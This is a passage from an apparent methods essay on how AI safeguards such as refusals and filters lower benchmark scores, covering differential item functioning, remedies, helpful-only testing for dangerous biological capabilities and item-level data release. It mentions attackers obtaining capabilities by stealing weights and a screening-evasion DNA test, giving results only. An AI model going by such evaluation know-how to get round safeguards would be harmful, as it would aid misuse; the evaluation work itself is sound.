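| None | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Delete the sensitive items | 80 | 80 |
| Separate parameters for each group | 79 | 79 |
| Report the two scores separately | 80 neutral, 45 sensitive | 80 neutral, 45 sensitive |
| Retest without safeguards | 79 | 76.5 |

Deleting the sensitive items is the simplest remedy, and it makes sense if they are incidental to what the test measures. A general reasoning benchmark loses little without a few puzzles that happen to mention malware. But if the test is meant to measure a model's knowledge of dangerous virology, the score of 80 that remains after deleting the virology items covers only the rest of biology.

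Deleting only the flagged items can be worse, because the result looks corrected when it isn't. In the earlier example of 40 sensitive items that were each 0.4 logits harder for focal models, testing each item separately would flag about six. The other 34 or so would remain and still lower the focal models' scores.

Zheng and Yang warn that their results don't justify removing items, and one of their checks supports this. They searched the dropped items for close substitutes for the retained ones, meaning items that drew on nearly the same mix of abilities and were about as difficult. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, fewer than 0.3 percent of the retained items (by weight) had a substitute that matched within half a logit. The retained and dropped halves of a test may therefore measure somewhat different things, although Zheng and Yang would have found more substitutes with a looser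 definition of a match. Some scoring procedures reduce the weight of items with DIF instead of dropping them, but that still removes part of the same ability.

The second remedy keeps every item. The analyst gives the sensitive items their own difficulty and discrimination in the focal group, while the anchors keep the same parameters in both groups. The anchors then determine how the groups compare, and the sensitive items still help distinguish one focal model from another. To return to the original scale, the analyst uses the model's estimated ability to calculate how many items it would pass with the reference group's parameters, which is 79 in the example.

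For the second model, however, 79 is wrong. The separate parameters account for the whole penalty, whatever its cause, so the correction gives the model credit for virology knowledge it lacks. The method also needs enough focal models to estimate a second set of parameters, and a shift in difficulty describes refusals poorly because they lower strong models' scores the most. The method works best for comparing general ability when the auditor already has evidence that safeguards caused the penalty.

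Separate scores for neutral and sensitive items don't identify the cause of a gap either, but reporting them doesn't require assuming one. They show that both models do well on neutral items and badly on sensitive ones, and a count of refusals beside the scores would show that the two cases differ. Only the retest measures the missing knowledge directly, and most auditors lack the access it requires.

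### Which score a buyer needs

A buyer needs to know how well the deployed system will work, including its refusals, filters and fallbacks. Correcting the score for safeguards would overstate the performance the buyer will get. The right total for the buyer is 76.5 for both models, if a tenth of the buyer's work also involves sensitive subjects.

A benchmark's share of questions on restricted subjects probably doesn't match a buyer's, so separate scores for restricted and unrestricted questions are useful. If a model scores 80 on unrestricted questions and 45 on restricted ones, a law firm that never asks about restricted subjects such as pathogens can expect about 80. A laboratory with half its questions on restricted subjects can expect 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45, or 62.5. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, while on Terminal-Bench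 2.1 they triggered in about a fifth of trials. Sessions and trials aren't equivalent units, but a benchmark clearly can't represent every customer's workload.

The test also has to be recent and use the buyer's access route, because filters and fallbacks change over time and differ between interfaces.

### Testing dangerous capabilities without safeguards

A judgment about dangerous capability needs to cover what the model could do if its safeguards failed, because attackers might get around them. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A score lowered by refusals would understate the capabilities such an attacker could obtain.

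Mythos itself isn't always enough for such a test, because its safety training still makes it refuse some requests. Anthropic therefore also uses a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that refusals tended to lower the results of three kinds of biological and chemical testing:

- attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help
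- trials of how much the model helps people
- automated tests on known biological weapons

Several of the published scores on these tasks therefore come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests related to novel weapons used the final Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. A loss as small as the 2.5 points in the constructed example would have lowered the first score to below 0.80.

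Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Refusals lower scores, so they might explain a result below a danger threshold but not one above it. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening, the model met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of the lowest level of concern. Counting refusals matters most for low results like this one, although Anthropic also doubts that this test predicts real-world success.

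A helpful-only snapshot can differ from the released model in other ways, and it may come from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses its testers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. The card is also inconsistent about which snapshots were tested. Its summary of the risk evaluations attributes all of them to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but its detailed account includes the earlier snapshot. Readers therefore need to see the tested version listed beside each score.

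Testing both the helpful-only and fully trained versions of a model helps distinguish what it can do from what it will do. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. The refusals alone would not have shown that the model lacked the capability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

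Outsiders can get some of this access. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can also apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An approved organization could compare Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2 to measure the effect of the filters. An auditor with access only to Fable should report its sensitive score as a measure of the deployed system, not of the model's underlying ability.

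### The case for releasing item-level data

Nobody can check a correction from total scores alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the items, test conditions, responses and score for each response. The paper's repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the exact input the model received, so an auditor can see whether a change of prompt might have affected the answer. Coverage varies from 11 to 252 models per dataset, and 11 is far too few for a DIF analysis.

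One of their examples is a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, which asks questions such as which animal Emily the wolf fears, given that wolves fear mice. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them, and the groups largely corresponded to the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore partly reflected a preference for naming particular animals, not only the deduction the task was meant to test, and a total score can conceal this.

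The main objection to publishing items is that developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and ruin the benchmark. The paper argues that publication also makes such contamination easier to detect, and it suggests holding some items back, delaying release or restricting access to verified researchers. The extra work is moderate because the responses already exist, though someone has to convert, check and store them.

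A correct answer about a pathogen or an exploit may be dangerous to publish. An auditor can still release the response matrix with item numbers in place of the text, along with each item's sensitivity label and a code for refusals, blocks and fallbacks. Others could then repeat the DIF tests and try different anchors. But they couldn't judge whether the labels were right or whether a neutral item contained an alarming keyword, so a few vetted reviewers should see the full text.

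### What to report

Small technical choices can change results too. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic didn't consider the differences meaningful, but a reader comparing an old score with a new one could easily have done so. A report on a safeguarded model should include:

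- the number of refusals, blocks and fallbacks, separately for sensitive and neutral items
- the scoring rule for each of these, with the sensitive and neutral scores shown separately
- the test dates
- the access route, including the exact model version, its safeguards, any fallback model and the test software
- the anchor items and how the auditor chose them
- the estimated penalty in logits and its effect on the total in points, both with confidence intervals
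- the item-level data, or a version without hazardous text
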